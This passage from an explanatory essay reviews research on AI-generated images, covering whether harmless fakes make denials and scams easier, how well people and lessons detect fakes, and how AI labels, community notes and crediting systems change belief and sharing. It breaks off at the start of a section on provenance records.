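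These participants' slower answers were less accurate. Accuracy was 72% for the fastest fifth of answers, which took about 12 seconds, and 61% for the slowest fifth, which took about two minutes. Unlike in the Northwestern and Utrecht test, participants chose how long to look, and they probably spent longest on the hardest pictures.

The four AI models in the same test never classified a real photograph as fake, but they detected only 5.9% of the images from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. A shop relying on one of them would have accepted most of the convincing fakes, though it would not have accused an honest customer.

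About half of untrained viewers might already suspect a genuine receipt, so a dishonest shopkeeper who receives one may not need to be good at lying. The test overstates this danger somewhat, because the researchers told participants that some images were AI-generated and showed them no other evidence, such as a bank record. The participants also weren't judges or insurance assessors. Nobody in the experiment denied anything, so it measures how much doubt a liar could exploit, but not how much a denial would add to that doubt.

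### Whether harmless fakes add to the gain

None of the experiments on denials measured or varied how many harmless-seeming fakes people had seen. Schiff and colleagues asked only whether people had heard of deepfakes. Arab News blamed "AI slop" for wearing down trust in genuine war footage, but offered no test of that claim.

Harmless fakes may have contributed to the false six-fingers rumour. People learned from earlier images, many of them probably harmless, that extra fingers are a sign of AI. DiResta and Goldstein used the same sign to identify AI images on Facebook pages full of cabins and cakes. Viewers may have learned it from such pages and then applied it to a press conference, but they could also have learned it from warnings, news articles or political fakes.

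There is also a theoretical reason to expect an effect. In a model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a denial is believable in proportion to how common people think fakes are. Suppose the minister who took an envelope of cash says the video is AI-generated, and Grace must decide whether to believe him. If she judges the video as she would a news photograph, she puts the chance that it is fake at 1%. If she judges it as she would her cat videos, she puts the chance at 15.5%, and the fake cat videos would have made his lie about fifteen times as believable. But she might start above 1% even without having seen any fake cat videos, because she might reason that ministers have enemies with a motive to forge evidence.

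Researchers could test this by adding a liar to the experiment described earlier, which compares people who have watched fake animal clips with people who have watched real ones. Everyone would then see a genuine video of an unfamiliar politician in a scandal, followed by either silence or a claim that the video was AI-generated. Let S be average support for the politician. The gain that harmless fakes add to the lie is

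D = (S with claim − S with silence, after fake clips) − (S with claim − S with silence, after real clips).

Suppose that after viewers see real clips, support is 2.0 out of 5 when the politician stays silent and 2.2 when they blame AI. After fake clips, the figures are 2.3 and 2.7. Lying raises support by 0.2 after real clips and 0.4 after fake ones, so D is 0.2. Support for the silent politician is also 0.3 higher after fake clips, because viewers doubt the video without being asked to. A researcher who looked only at the politician who lied would attribute the whole 0.5 increase, from 2.2 to 2.7, to the lie, although 0.3 of it came from general doubt.

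A third group could watch political deepfakes, to test whether harmless clips have a distinct effect or any fake has the same one. Including a denial that doesn't mention AI would show whether the mention matters. The experiment would have to be large, because D is a difference between two differences. If D were 0.14 standard deviations, the size of the one gain against video that Schiff and colleagues found, researchers would need about 6,400 people across the four basic groups for an 80% chance of detecting it. The largest of their five experiments had 4,432.

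## Whether harmless fakes make later deception easier

Someone who posts a fake picture to raise money for invented flood victims needs viewers who believe the picture or don't mind that it is false. A minister filmed taking a bribe, by contrast, gains when people doubt real evidence. Harmless-seeming fakes could help the scammer by making a picture familiar enough to seem real, making people more tolerant of fakes, or gathering an audience to exploit later. They could also make the scam harder, if people who have seen many harmless fakes get better at spotting the next one.

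### Seeing the same picture again

People are more likely to believe a claim they have come across before. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* traces this finding to an early survey by Floyd Allport and a colleague, in which people were more likely to believe rumours they had already heard. In a typical experiment, participants read some statements and later rate the truth of a list that mixes them with new ones. They rate the repeated statements as truer by about half a standard deviation, so the average repeated statement seems truer than roughly 69% of the new ones. Psychologists usually attribute this to fluency, meaning that familiar material is easier to take in and people treat that ease as a sign of truth.

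The illusory truth effect holds for rumours, fake news and product claims as well as trivia, according to *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that the more often people saw a statement, the more they believed it.

Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Registered report*, tested whether the same thing happens with images. A journal accepts a registered report based on its plan, before the researchers collect any data, so the results can't influence the decision. Participants looked at real photographs and AI-generated images. Later they saw some of these again, mixed with new ones, and judged whether each showed a real person, place or event. They judged the repeated images more credible than the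 new ones, whether real or AI-generated. The effect was similar across different kinds of image and varied little from one image to the next.

Tel Aviv University's *TAU study highlights risks of using AI in visual media* describes this as the first demonstration for images. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* reports that Smelter and Calvillo had already found the effect for false news, in a study of how pictures influence judgements of accuracy. The TAU study is new in having people judge the picture itself.

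Repetition raised the credibility of real and AI images alike, so there is no sign that it made people worse at telling them apart. It made them more likely to judge any image they had seen before as real, which is the opposite of a suspicion bias. On a social media feed, though, only the popular pictures get repeated, and Drolsbach and colleagues found that AI posts on X got more reposts than comparable misleading posts.

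The effect was stronger among participants who generally rated images as less credible. One explanation, from Tel Aviv University, is that cautious people may rely more on repetition as a sign of truth. Another possibility is that sceptics have more room to raise their ratings, since someone who already rates nearly every image as real can't rate a repeated one much higher. Chance could also add to the pattern if the measure of scepticism includes ratings of the new images, because a participant who happens to rate those images low will both seem more sceptical and show a bigger gap between repeated and new images.

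Some people seem to respond to repetition more than others. In *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 113 and 430 people, each with five sessions over 33 days, and found substantial and stable differences. Whatever explains the sceptics' results, a general habit of doubt did not protect people from a fake they had seen before.

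These experiments provide little evidence about new fakes, because they found that familiar images gained credibility compared with images the viewer hadn't seen. Someone who has watched the rabbit clip five times may find that clip more believable, but a scammer's new picture would be unfamiliar. People might still find it more believable if it looked like something familiar, such as another night-time security video. To test this, researchers could show people AI clips of garden animals and then have them judge the same clips, new clips of the same kind and new clips of a different kind.

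The repetition effect could help a later deception even if it doesn't extend to new pictures. Suppose an AI picture of a flooded street circulates in May as digital art, and somebody reposts it in September with a donation link. People who half remember the picture may find it more believable than one they have never seen. The Houston shark returned with new captions in much this way. But a scammer who generates a new picture for each appeal, as cheap image generators encourage, loses the advantage of familiarity. The repetition effect is well supported for the same picture, so it matters most for the few fakes that spread very widely. For other fakes it is only a conjecture.

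### Becoming more tolerant of fakes

People could also stop minding that pictures are fake. Effron and Raj (2020), in *Misinformation and Morality*, tested whether repetition has this effect, using 12 false headlines about American politics, each with a photograph. In one experiment, 138 people saw six of the headlines four times. The researchers then told them that all 12 were false and asked how unethical it would be to publish each one. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating was 66.4 for the repeated headlines and 70.4 for the new ones.

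Participants did not find the repeated headlines more accurate than the new ones, but they were slightly more willing to "like" and share them, and slightly less inclined to block an acquaintance who posted them. These intentions were weak for both kinds of headline. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average for sharing was 1.62 for repeated headlines and 1.49 for new ones.

A single earlier viewing produced a smaller effect. Among 796 people, the average unethicality rating was 75.7 for headlines they had seen once before and 77.1 for new ones. In another experiment, Effron and Raj asked some participants to go by their first instinct and others to type two reasons before each rating. Repetition lowered the ratings by 2.8 points among people who went by instinct and by 1.4 among those who gave reasons, though the difference between the groups could be chance. Giving reasons also raised the ratings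 by about four points overall, more than repetition lowered them.

Four points out of 100 is a small change, and participants judged the headlines only a few minutes after first seeing them. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron ran a study closer to everyday life. For 15 days they texted 607 people headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. On day 16 the participants rated eight false headlines they had received up to 15 times each and eight false headlines they had not received.

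Participants rated the repeated wrongdoings as less unethical (79.4 versus 80.9) and more likely to be true (51.1 versus 47.3). The effect on moral ratings was about half the size of that in similar laboratory experiments. Each further message made less difference than the one before, and about two thirds of the effect was associated with a fall in anger.

These participants judged the company's conduct, whereas Effron and Raj's participants judged publishing a falsehood, which is closer to sharing a fake. Anger is a poor fit for harmless-seeming fakes, since a video of a rabbit on a trampoline is unlikely to make people angry. People may be irritated at being fooled, and that irritation could fade with each new clip, but neither experiment measured it.

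A larger problem makes these results hard to use for predicting what people will do with the next fake. Both experiments compared repeated headlines with new ones judged by the same people, so they could miss a change that affected both. For example, if people would normally rate a false headline 70 for unethicality, reading a batch of false headlines might lead them to rate the repeated ones 64 and the new ones 67. The comparison would show the three-point difference between repeated and new headlines but miss the three-point drop common to both. Detecting a general loss of standards would require another group that had seen only true headlines.

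One famous case shows people tolerating an AI image they knew was fake. In October 2024, after Hurricane Helene flooded parts of the south-eastern United States, a picture of a crying girl in a boat, clutching a puppy, spread online. Some people used it to attack the federal government's response to the disaster. When other users pointed out that it was AI-generated, some of those who had shared it defended it anyway. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee from Georgia, wrote that she didn't know where the picture had come from and that it didn't matter, because it represented what people were really going through.

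The picture of the girl is a borderline case of a harmless-seeming fake. Nobody lost money by feeling sorry for her, but the picture had a political use from early on. Desensitisation also isn't needed to explain much of why people defended it. Effron and Raj cite research showing that people excuse a blatant falsehood more easily after imagining how it could have been true, and the floods had left real children homeless. They also cite evidence that people find misinformation more acceptable when it supports their politics. Someone who had never seen an AI image could defend the picture for both reasons.

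The experiments suggest that people find it slightly less wrong to spread a particular falsehood after seeing it repeatedly. They don't show that months of watching charming AI clips make people more willing to forgive a fake appeal for money.

### Audiences collected with harmless pictures

Scammers can also use harmless fakes without changing anyone's judgement or standards, as the operators of some Facebook pages in DiResta and Goldstein's study did.

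Suppose 10,000 people see an AI picture of a wood carving, and 2,000 of them believe it is real. Of the 300 people who leave a comment praising the carver's skill, 200 are believers. A scammer who wrote to viewers at random would reach a believer one time in five, but a scammer who wrote only to the people who left praise would reach a believer two times in three. The comments would help the scammer find people who were fooled, even if seeing the picture left every viewer's ability to spot fakes unchanged.

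How often such pages turn to fraud is unknown, because DiResta and Goldstein did not estimate the share. Many of the pages they studied had changed their names, which suggests that owners often put an existing audience to a new use, but a new name does not prove a sale or a scam. They did not include political persuasion among the purposes they used to sort the pages. In the Philippines, VERA Files found a fake news anchor promising parents money for schooling. The subject was political, but the page appears to have been run for views.

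Researchers have watched pages do this for spam and scams, while the case for political use rests mostly on how useful a page with 81,000 followers would be to a campaign. Even so, this is the best-supported way that harmless fakes could help later deception.

### Lessons that improve detection

Harmless fakes might instead teach people to recognise AI images, and researchers have shown that short lessons can help. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, 192 people judged 120 images each, looked at a few labelled examples and then took a second test. They identified 42% of the AI images before seeing the examples and 56% afterwards, while their acceptance of real images rose from 78% to 82%. Discernment (d′) rose from 0.56 to about 1.06, and the gain does not appear to have come from rejecting more real photographs.

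The examples may mainly have taught people to ignore the effects of compression, which makes the result less impressive as a lesson about AI. Some of the images were original files, while others had been blurred by passing through messaging apps or by being photographed from a screen or printout. Among people judging everyday scenes, the share of AI images they caught barely changed for original files (65% to 66%) but rose from 47% to 66% for images that had passed through the apps. Learning to ignore compression is still useful, since most pictures in a feed have lost quality in the same way. But everyone saw the examples, so some of the improvement could have come from taking the test twice, and the researchers didn't check whether it lasted.

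In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five short lessons or to no lesson, and tested people again two weeks later. They analysed the answers of 1,112. The first lesson listed common errors in AI images, such as merged fingers, glossy skin and impossible shadows. The second added example pictures to the list, and the third turned it into a game with points and a timer. The fourth was ten rounds of guessing with immediate feedback, and the fifth was a short explanation of how image generators work.

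| Lesson | AI images caught, straight after | Real images accepted, straight after | AI images caught, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 84% | 64% |
| Written tips | 69% | 83% | 68% |
| Tips with example pictures | 74% | 80% | 68% |
| Game | 66% | 81% | 62% |
| Ten rounds with feedback | 60% | 84% | 64% |
| How generators work | 64% | 84% | 64% |

In this experiment, only the written tips and the illustrated tips clearly improved detection of AI images. Two weeks later, people given either kind still led those given no lesson by four or five percentage points, but that difference could be chance. In a second experiment with 561 people, the illustrated tips raised detection from 68% to 81%, and a clear lead of about nine points remained after two weeks. The gain therefore shrinks over time but may not disappear.

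Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their tests could not confirm that any change in the acceptance of real photographs was smaller than five percentage points. People who had seen the illustrated tips accepted 80% of real photographs, compared with 84% for those with no lesson, and the data were compatible with a true drop of as much as nine points. In the second experiment, the game lowered acceptance of real images from 83% to 75%.

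In the first experiment, the illustrated tips made people somewhat better at telling real images from fake ones and also readier to say "fake". Signal detection measures calculated from the group averages show both effects. Discernment (d′) was 1.28 without a lesson and 1.49 with the tips, while the lean toward answering "real" (c) fell from +0.35 to +0.09. The second experiment had similar results, with a larger gain in discernment (from 1.45 to 1.84) and a slightly smaller shift in lean.

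The shift did no harm in a test where two thirds of the images were AI-generated, but it would do harm in a feed of mostly real pictures. Geissler and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which similar tips did reduce acceptance of authentic images.

The tips also reduced the share of recognised fakes that people said they would share, from about 15% to 6%. That effect had disappeared two weeks later, and the second experiment did not reproduce it. Learning to spot fakes does not reliably stop people like Emil, who knew the image of the pope's coat was fake and posted it as a joke.

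### Why scrolling teaches less than a lesson

People who scroll past many AI images get very little teaching in how to recognise them. Geissler and colleagues found no measurable benefit among people who had taken their test two weeks earlier, without a lesson or any answers, compared with people who had never taken it. Even ten rounds with answers did not help. The researchers suggest that ten may be too few, citing an earlier study in which 128 rounds of feedback improved people's judgement of synthetic faces, although their accuracy stayed close to chance.

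People who have been told that a video is fake may still take it for real when they see it again. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) had 110 people judge 40 videos of people speaking, half of them deepfakes, and told them the right answer after each one. When the participants judged the same videos again, their accuracy rose only from 63% to 68%. They called 49% of the deepfakes real the first time and 39% the second time, and they got 18% of the judgements they had first made correctly wrong. A second set of videos gave similar results.

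Learning which videos were real didn't help people accept them, either. They called 24% of the real videos fake beforehand and 25% afterward. The test used the same videos both times, so it can't show whether people would do better with new ones.

The effect of seeing a fake again may depend on whether people have learned that it is fake. Grinfeld and colleagues found that repeated fakes seemed more credible, while in Hashmi and colleagues' experiment, where people learned whether the images were real, fewer fakes passed as real the second time. The two experiments differ in many ways, but ordinary scrolling is closer to the first, because someone who sees the rabbits on four accounts usually finds nothing under any of the posts saying whether they are real.

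The feedback people do get on their guesses is unrepresentative. Suppose Grace watches 100 AI clips over a month, recognises 60 as fake and takes 40 for real. Later she reads articles exposing two of those 40. As far as she knows, she has caught 60 out of 62 fakes, or 97%, when the true figure is 60%. She doesn't find out about her other 38 mistakes, which would be the most useful ones to learn from.

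People overrate themselves even with better information. At the end of the study, when participants had just received an answer for every video, Hashmi and colleagues asked how confident they were in their judgements of the first set. Their confidence averaged 78%, but their accuracy over both rounds was 66%.

Almost all the news Grace gets is also about fakes. Articles report that a popular clip was AI-generated far more often than they confirm that a charming clip was real, so she learns what fakes look like but not how odd real footage can be. Geissler and colleagues describe a study by Chen and colleagues in which repeated training on synthetic faces made people more inclined to call any face synthetic. Chen and colleagues suspected this happened because the training lacked real faces. The intelligence analysts' course included a few real images and did not make them much more suspicious,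 so a few real examples may be enough to prevent this. Grace's feed, however, rarely labels real images as real.

What she learns can also go out of date. The tips about hands and glossy skin describe errors that image generators make less often each year, and people who relied on the extra-finger rule were misled about Netanyahu's press conference. The illustrated lesson used the pope in his puffer coat as its example of a scene that was unlikely in real life. That cue would not have helped with the kitchen on Facebook, which looked ordinary.

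Inoculation, an approach from persuasion psychology, offers a better model for how a harmless fake might protect people. It shows people a weakened example of a misleading technique, or explains the technique, before they encounter a real attempt to mislead them. Most of the research uses text, but Geissler and colleagues review some work on pictures. In one study, explaining how an image had been manipulated reduced people's belief in its message. In another, cues on short videos helped adolescents recognise misleading tactics on TikTok.

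Geissler and colleagues warn that inoculation teaches people about tactics and doesn't train them to see the flaws in an image. For harmless-seeming fakes this may be an advantage. The rabbit clip looked like security-camera footage, whose blur hides mistakes. Someone who understands that trick can be wary of the next grainy clip with a plausible story, even if it has no visible flaws. An article explaining the trick could teach it to readers, but people who only watched the clip would have no reason to suspect a trick.

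## What labels change

A label on the rabbit clip would have reached viewers who never read an article about it. Labels for AI images can describe how someone made the image (process labels, such as "AI-generated") or warn that it may deceive people (harm labels, such as "Misleading" or "False"). A platform can put process labels on every synthetic image it finds, from jokes to frauds. These labels are meant to inform, so the platform may not mind if people keep sharing the images. Harm labels are meant to make people believe and share a post less, so the platform has to judge which posts are dangerous enough to need one.

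The rabbits would probably never get a harm label, because believing they are real seems to harm nobody. For most harmless-seeming fakes, the practical choice is between a process label and no label.

### Which wordings lower belief

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label in survey experiments with 7,579 Americans in October and December 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some posts had a label, shown as a small banner beneath the image, and others had none. Participants said how likely they were to share, like or comment on the post. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed its main claim.

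Every kind of label lowered belief compared with no label. The table shows by how much, in standard deviations. The three approximate figures are calculated from the average effects the researchers published.

| Experiment | Message of the label | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| October | AI-generated | −0.14 |
| October | False | −0.23 |
| October | Manipulated | −0.27 |
| December | Edited or digitally altered | about −0.17 |
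| December | Could mislead people | about −0.21 |
| December | AI-generated | about −0.23 |
| December | Altered, and could mislead people | −0.28 |
| December | AI-generated, and could mislead people | −0.34 |

These changes are modest. With a fall of 0.14, about 56% of the people who saw no label believed the post more than the average person who saw the label did. With a fall of 0.34, the figure is about 63%. The difference between the two results for the AI label could be due to chance. Combining the messages helped, but the effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects, about 0.44. Viewers seem to treat either message as a general reason for caution, so the second adds less than the first.

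The AI label hardly changed what people said they would do with the post. It lowered their willingness to share it by 0.04 standard deviations in October and 0.07 in December, and both differences could be due to chance. In October, the labels that didn't mention AI clearly reduced people's willingness to share and like the post. Their effects were smaller in December, and many were too small to distinguish from chance. Clayton and colleagues found a similar gap with headlines in 2020. A "Rated false" tag reduced belief in the headlines but didn't measurably reduce people's stated willingness to share them.

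Participants found the AI label more helpful for understanding how the image was made than the "False" label (by 0.38 standard deviations) or the "Misleading" label (by 0.65). A platform that only wants to inform people could call that a success. But participants also used the AI label to judge whether the post's claim was true, which the label doesn't show.

All the images in these experiments came with misleading claims. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that much AI-generated content is entertainment and call for research on whether labels work differently on it.

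### When only some fakes carry a label

Platforms can't find every synthetic image, so some go unlabeled. If viewers take a missing label as a sign that an image is real, labeling some synthetic images will make the unlabeled ones more believable, which is called the implied authenticity effect.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the effect of labels in April 2025 on 877 German Instagram users. Each saw twelve Instagram-style posts, mostly about politics, six with authentic news photographs and six with generated or altered images. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six fakes, chosen at random, had a label, which was headed "AI-generated" in one group and "Misleading" in the other. Participants rated whether the event in each image had really taken place.

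The AI label lowered the perceived authenticity of the fakes by 0.27 standard deviations, and the "Misleading" label lowered it by 0.28. The similarity makes sense because both labels said that the post contained AI-generated media, and the "Misleading" label added only that the post might be misleading.

People who had already seen a label rated unlabelled images 0.057 standard deviations higher, about a fifth of the direct effect. Whether this is good depends on which images gained. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants rated the real photographs about 0.63 on average and the unlabelled fakes about 0.27. Ratings rose by 0.024 points for the real photographs and 0.011 for the unlabelled fakes, though the gain for the fakes could be chance. The best guess is that labels mostly restored a little trust in real pictures, but the experiment was too small to rule out that the difference between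 the two gains was chance.

The analysis may also overstate the gain. The researchers counted an image as affected only if the participant had already seen a label, so affected images tended to come later in the sequence. If participants became more trusting as they went along, that would look like an effect of the labels.

Suppose the fakes gain just as much as the real photographs. Let c be the share of fakes that carry a label. Each labelled fake loses 0.27 standard deviations of belief, and each unlabelled fake gains a fifth of that, or 0.054. The two effects cancel out when

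c × 0.27 = (1 − c) × 0.054,

which gives c = 1/6. If a platform labels 10 fakes out of 100, the labelled ones lose 2.7 in total and the others gain about 4.9, so people believe the fakes more on average than they would without labels. If it labels 50, the loss is 13.5 and the gain 2.7. Using the smaller gain that the researchers measured for fakes alone, the threshold falls to about one in nine. An audit cited by LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, found platform labels on 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified, which is above both thresholds.

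The threshold is only a rough guide, because Pawelczyk and colleagues tested a single level of coverage, with labels on half of the fakes. Someone who rarely sees a label probably infers little from its absence, so the gain may grow with coverage. If it grows in proportion, it would be 0.108 × c, which equals 0.054 when half the fakes have labels. The total loss, c × 0.27, would then exceed the total gain, (1 − c) × 0.108 × c, at every level of coverage, and there would be no threshold.

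The size of the gain is also uncertain. The margin of error runs from 0.014 to 0.100, so the threshold could be anywhere between one fake in twenty and one in four. The participants were at ease online and young, with an average age of 31, and older users might respond differently.

Other experiments disagree about how much labelling some posts makes unlabelled ones seem more authentic. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reported this effect in two experiments with 11,044 people. *It Works When It Works* (Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, 2025) found almost no overall effect on unlabelled fakes, and attributes this to two effects that cancelled out. Seeing labelled images implied that later unlabelled ones were authentic, but it also made people more sceptical of images in general. Wolf and colleagues similarly found that clearly labelled AI videos made people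 more doubtful about the real videos that followed.

Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a version of the effect with false headlines in 2020. When some headlines carried warnings, people believed the others more, and this increase was about a third the size of the drop in belief for the headlines with warnings. When the researchers also put a "Verified" label on some headlines, the effect disappeared, because the absence of a warning no longer suggested that somebody had checked the story. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest trying a "Human-made" label on pictures in the same way.

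### The cost to true posts

A label that says how something was made can make people doubt a true claim. In 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported two experiments on headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it was less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI model had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling it "False". Participants didn't think "AI-generated" meant "False", but they assumed that AI had written the whole item without human supervision.

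*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) examined the same problem with pictures. Its 1,354 participants in the United States and the European Union saw news posts that combined true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. They seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false and, to some extent, the absence of a label as a sign that it was true, rather than thinking harder about the posts.

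Labels helped people reject false claims that came with AI images. People correctly rejected 84.9% of these claims when the image was labeled and 82.1% when it wasn't. But labels also made people more likely to reject true claims with AI images and to believe false claims with human-made images. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones (d′ of 0.41, against 0.47 without labels), though the difference was barely statistically significant.

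Taking a label as a warning is an understandable error, because it works well if most AI images accompany false claims. The researchers found too few true posts with AI images on fact-checking sites, so they took false posts and rewrote the captions to make them true. But fact-checking sites mostly collect false claims, so the shortage of true posts there is not a measure of how often AI images illustrate true claims elsewhere.

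*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labels also lowered belief in true political news posts and made people less willing to share them. In an experiment on text posts in the style of the Chinese network Weibo, the 433 participants trusted true science posts less when they had an AI label, but trusted false ones more, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*. Most of the experiments with pictures found the opposite for false posts, so the increase in trust may apply only to text, or only to these topics.

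Labeling harmless-seeming fakes probably does a little harm. Someone might post an AI picture of a slow loris with an accurate caption explaining that the species is threatened and makes a poor pet. If viewers take the label to mean the caption is false, they could reject useful facts.

### Wrong labels and labels nobody notices

A wrong AI label on a real photograph can influence people as much as a correct one. Sanderson and colleagues found that AI labels made people think a person had contributed less to an image, whether or not AI had made it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed one group some human-made images with AI labels and some AI images without them. This group still relied on the labels, and overall they were no better or worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw only correct labels.

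Automatic detection would produce such errors regularly. LeeYouk and Karahalios tested a public detector that caught 73% of fully AI-generated images and wrongly flagged 3% of real ones. In a feed of 1,000 pictures, 100 of them AI-generated, it would correctly label 73 and wrongly label 27 photographs, so 27% of its labels would be wrong despite its 3% error rate on real photographs. It caught only 35% of photographs partly altered with AI and wrongly flagged 6% of the unaltered versions.

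Partly altered pictures are hard to label even when nobody disputes the facts. One fake in Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment was a real photograph of the activist Greta Thunberg with the words on her sign changed. "AI-generated" would wrongly suggest that the whole scene was invented, so "Misleading" might be a better label. AI labels also worried an image-maker whom LeeYouk and Karahalios interviewed. This person had used AI to extend pictures to fit a magazine layout without disclosing it, and feared that viewers who saw an AI label would assume the entire post was AI-made and scroll past.

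Many viewers don't notice labels. In Adena and colleagues' experiment, only about half of the people who saw a labeled AI copy said afterwards that it was AI-generated. Some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants also said they missed the banner at first, even with only one post to look at. If half of them missed it, an average fall in belief of 0.14 would mean a fall of about 0.28 among those who noticed. More people would notice larger banners, or screens that hide an image until the viewer taps it, but these would also interrupt viewers more often.

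People may also get used to labels. Participants in these experiments saw one or three labels, while Facebook users collectively saw Meta's AI label about 13 billion times a day in October 2024. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that labels lose some of their effect when people see them repeatedly. Labelling every harmless-seeming AI image might therefore make the label less effective on the rare fake that matters, although it would also leave fewer unlabelled fakes for viewers to mistake for real.

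### Notes, fact checks and credits

A label might work better if it came from someone viewers trust. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, compared three sources in an experiment with 1,018 Dutch adults. Each participant saw a false post about climate change or immigration, illustrated with one of ten images the researchers had made with the image generator Grok. The post had an AI label, a fact-checkers' label, a community note or no correction. All three corrections said that AI had made the picture and that the post's claim was misleading, so only the source differed.

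| Source of the correction | Credibility of the image (1 to 7) | Agreement with the false claim (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.72 | 3.07 |
| AI label | 3.50 | 2.84 |
| Fact-checkers | 3.46 | 2.76 |
| Community note | 3.33 | 2.69 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Weikmann and colleagues conclude that labels were ineffective overall. Their results don't rule out a modest effect. The AI label lowered credibility by about 0.13 standard deviations, close to the 0.14 fall in belief that Wittenberg and colleagues found in October. An experiment of this size would detect an effect like that only about three times in ten. Averaged across the three corrections, credibility was about 0.17 standard deviations lower than with no correction, a difference unlikely to be due to chance if the groups were of similar size.

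Community notes did best on immigration. Agreement with the false claim averaged 2.56 among people who saw a note and 3.31 among people who saw no correction. Notes reduced the credibility of the images most among people who were hostile to immigration or distrusted fact-checkers, which suggests that they can influence viewers who would dismiss an expert. But this result comes from half of the sample and is one of many comparisons. Most misleading AI posts on X never get a note that viewers can see.

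LeeYouk and Karahalios built a system that gives viewers far more information than a label does. When people post a picture, they can record the original photograph, their instructions to the AI model and their reason for using it, and mark the parts that AI changed. Viewers can open this record, see how often the person has disclosed AI use before, and blur the altered parts. The researchers call this crediting because it is meant to reward people for disclosing their use of AI.

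Fifteen viewers tried the system on nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. In 26 of their 135 ratings, they were comfortable with the disclosure but still distrusted the picture. One viewer trusted AI images less even when the publisher voluntarily disclosed the use of AI. Viewers rated a fully generated example 1.53 out of 5 for credibility, a partly generated one 2.33 and an unaltered one 4.27, though the pictures also showed different things. The researchers suggest that lower trust may be an appropriate response to learning how an image was made.

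Another fifteen participants, all content creators, used the system to describe the same three pictures, and they often disagreed. For a fully AI-generated picture of an airstrike, nine selected "scene simulation", two selected "visual enhancement" and one selected "audio cleanup", although a still image has no audio. Completing the disclosures for all three typically took 17 minutes. Seven participants found this time-consuming, and eight thought that detailed disclosure could discourage people from using AI. The study was small and didn't compare crediting with a plain label. The system might suit newsrooms, but someone posting a funny picture of a rabbit is unlikely to fill in the form.

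### Labelling a joke as a joke

Kelly Garrett and Shannon Poulsen tested a simpler kind of explanation in two studies. People were more likely to recognise inaccurate Facebook posts as false when the posts were labelled as humour than when they were labelled as flagged by fact-checkers, according to Ohio State University's *Garrett and Poulsen Publish "Flagging Facebook Falsehoods"* (2019). Garrett suspected that the humour label worked because it explained why the claim was false, while a bare statement that something is false leaves people wondering why anyone would have posted it.

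A label such as "Made as a joke with AI" would have suited the picture of the pope in a puffer coat, which Pablo Xavier made as a joke. It would have explained the image to viewers who had never heard of Midjourney. People like Leonardo Alpuche, who reposted the picture because it was funny, would have had little reason to object, since the label doesn't imply that anyone lied.

A humour label depends on makers admitting they are joking. The rabbit clip's caption about a security camera would have been pointless beside one. The studies also tested inaccurate claims in Facebook posts, not realistic pictures. People may stop believing a false claim once they know it was a joke, but a convincing picture still looks like a record of something that happened.

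### Pictures people share without caring

Labels help most when people want to know whether a picture is real. Of the three imaginary people who shared the picture of the pope's coat, only Dora, who thought it was real, would clearly have learned something from an AI label. Emil already knew it was fake, and Farid, who had never wondered, might have liked the coat anyway.

A label that people only half notice may not deter even those who share a clip because it would be remarkable if true. In the earlier example, the rabbit clip scored 3.6 for a viewer who thought it had a 40% chance of being real. If a label lowered her estimate to 35%, the clip would score 3.15, still far above the bus shelter's 1. Labels' weak effects on belief may help explain why they have so little effect on sharing.

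*Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) reports the closest available test, in which 105 people saw AI-generated images with basic, moderate or very detailed labels. More detail made the labels seem more transparent but didn't change how much people engaged with the images. People trusted images more, and engaged with them more, when little was at stake. A more detailed label would probably not persuade many people to scroll past a rabbit clip.

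A label could still affect what viewers remember. The words "AI-generated" beneath a clip of a lion cuddling a lamb would give a viewer a reason not to draw conclusions about lions from it, even if she shared it anyway. None of these experiments tested whether labels have this effect.

Meta no longer recommends realistic AI images without a label, so someone who wants a clip of AI rabbits to reach strangers on Facebook or Instagram has a reason to add one. These experiments suggest that the label will reduce the clip's shares only slightly.

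## What provenance records and marking laws can do

Meta can enforce its rule against unlabelled AI images only if it can recognise them without the maker's disclosure. Software that judges a picture by its appearance makes many mistakes, so engineers have looked for ways to attach evidence of origin when a file is made. AI companies can mark the images their models generate, or camera makers can have their cameras sign photographs. If only AI companies act, an unmarked picture may be a photograph or may come from a generator that adds no mark. Signing by camera makers alone would leave photographs from older phones with no more evidence of origin than fakes have.

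### A photograph with a signed record

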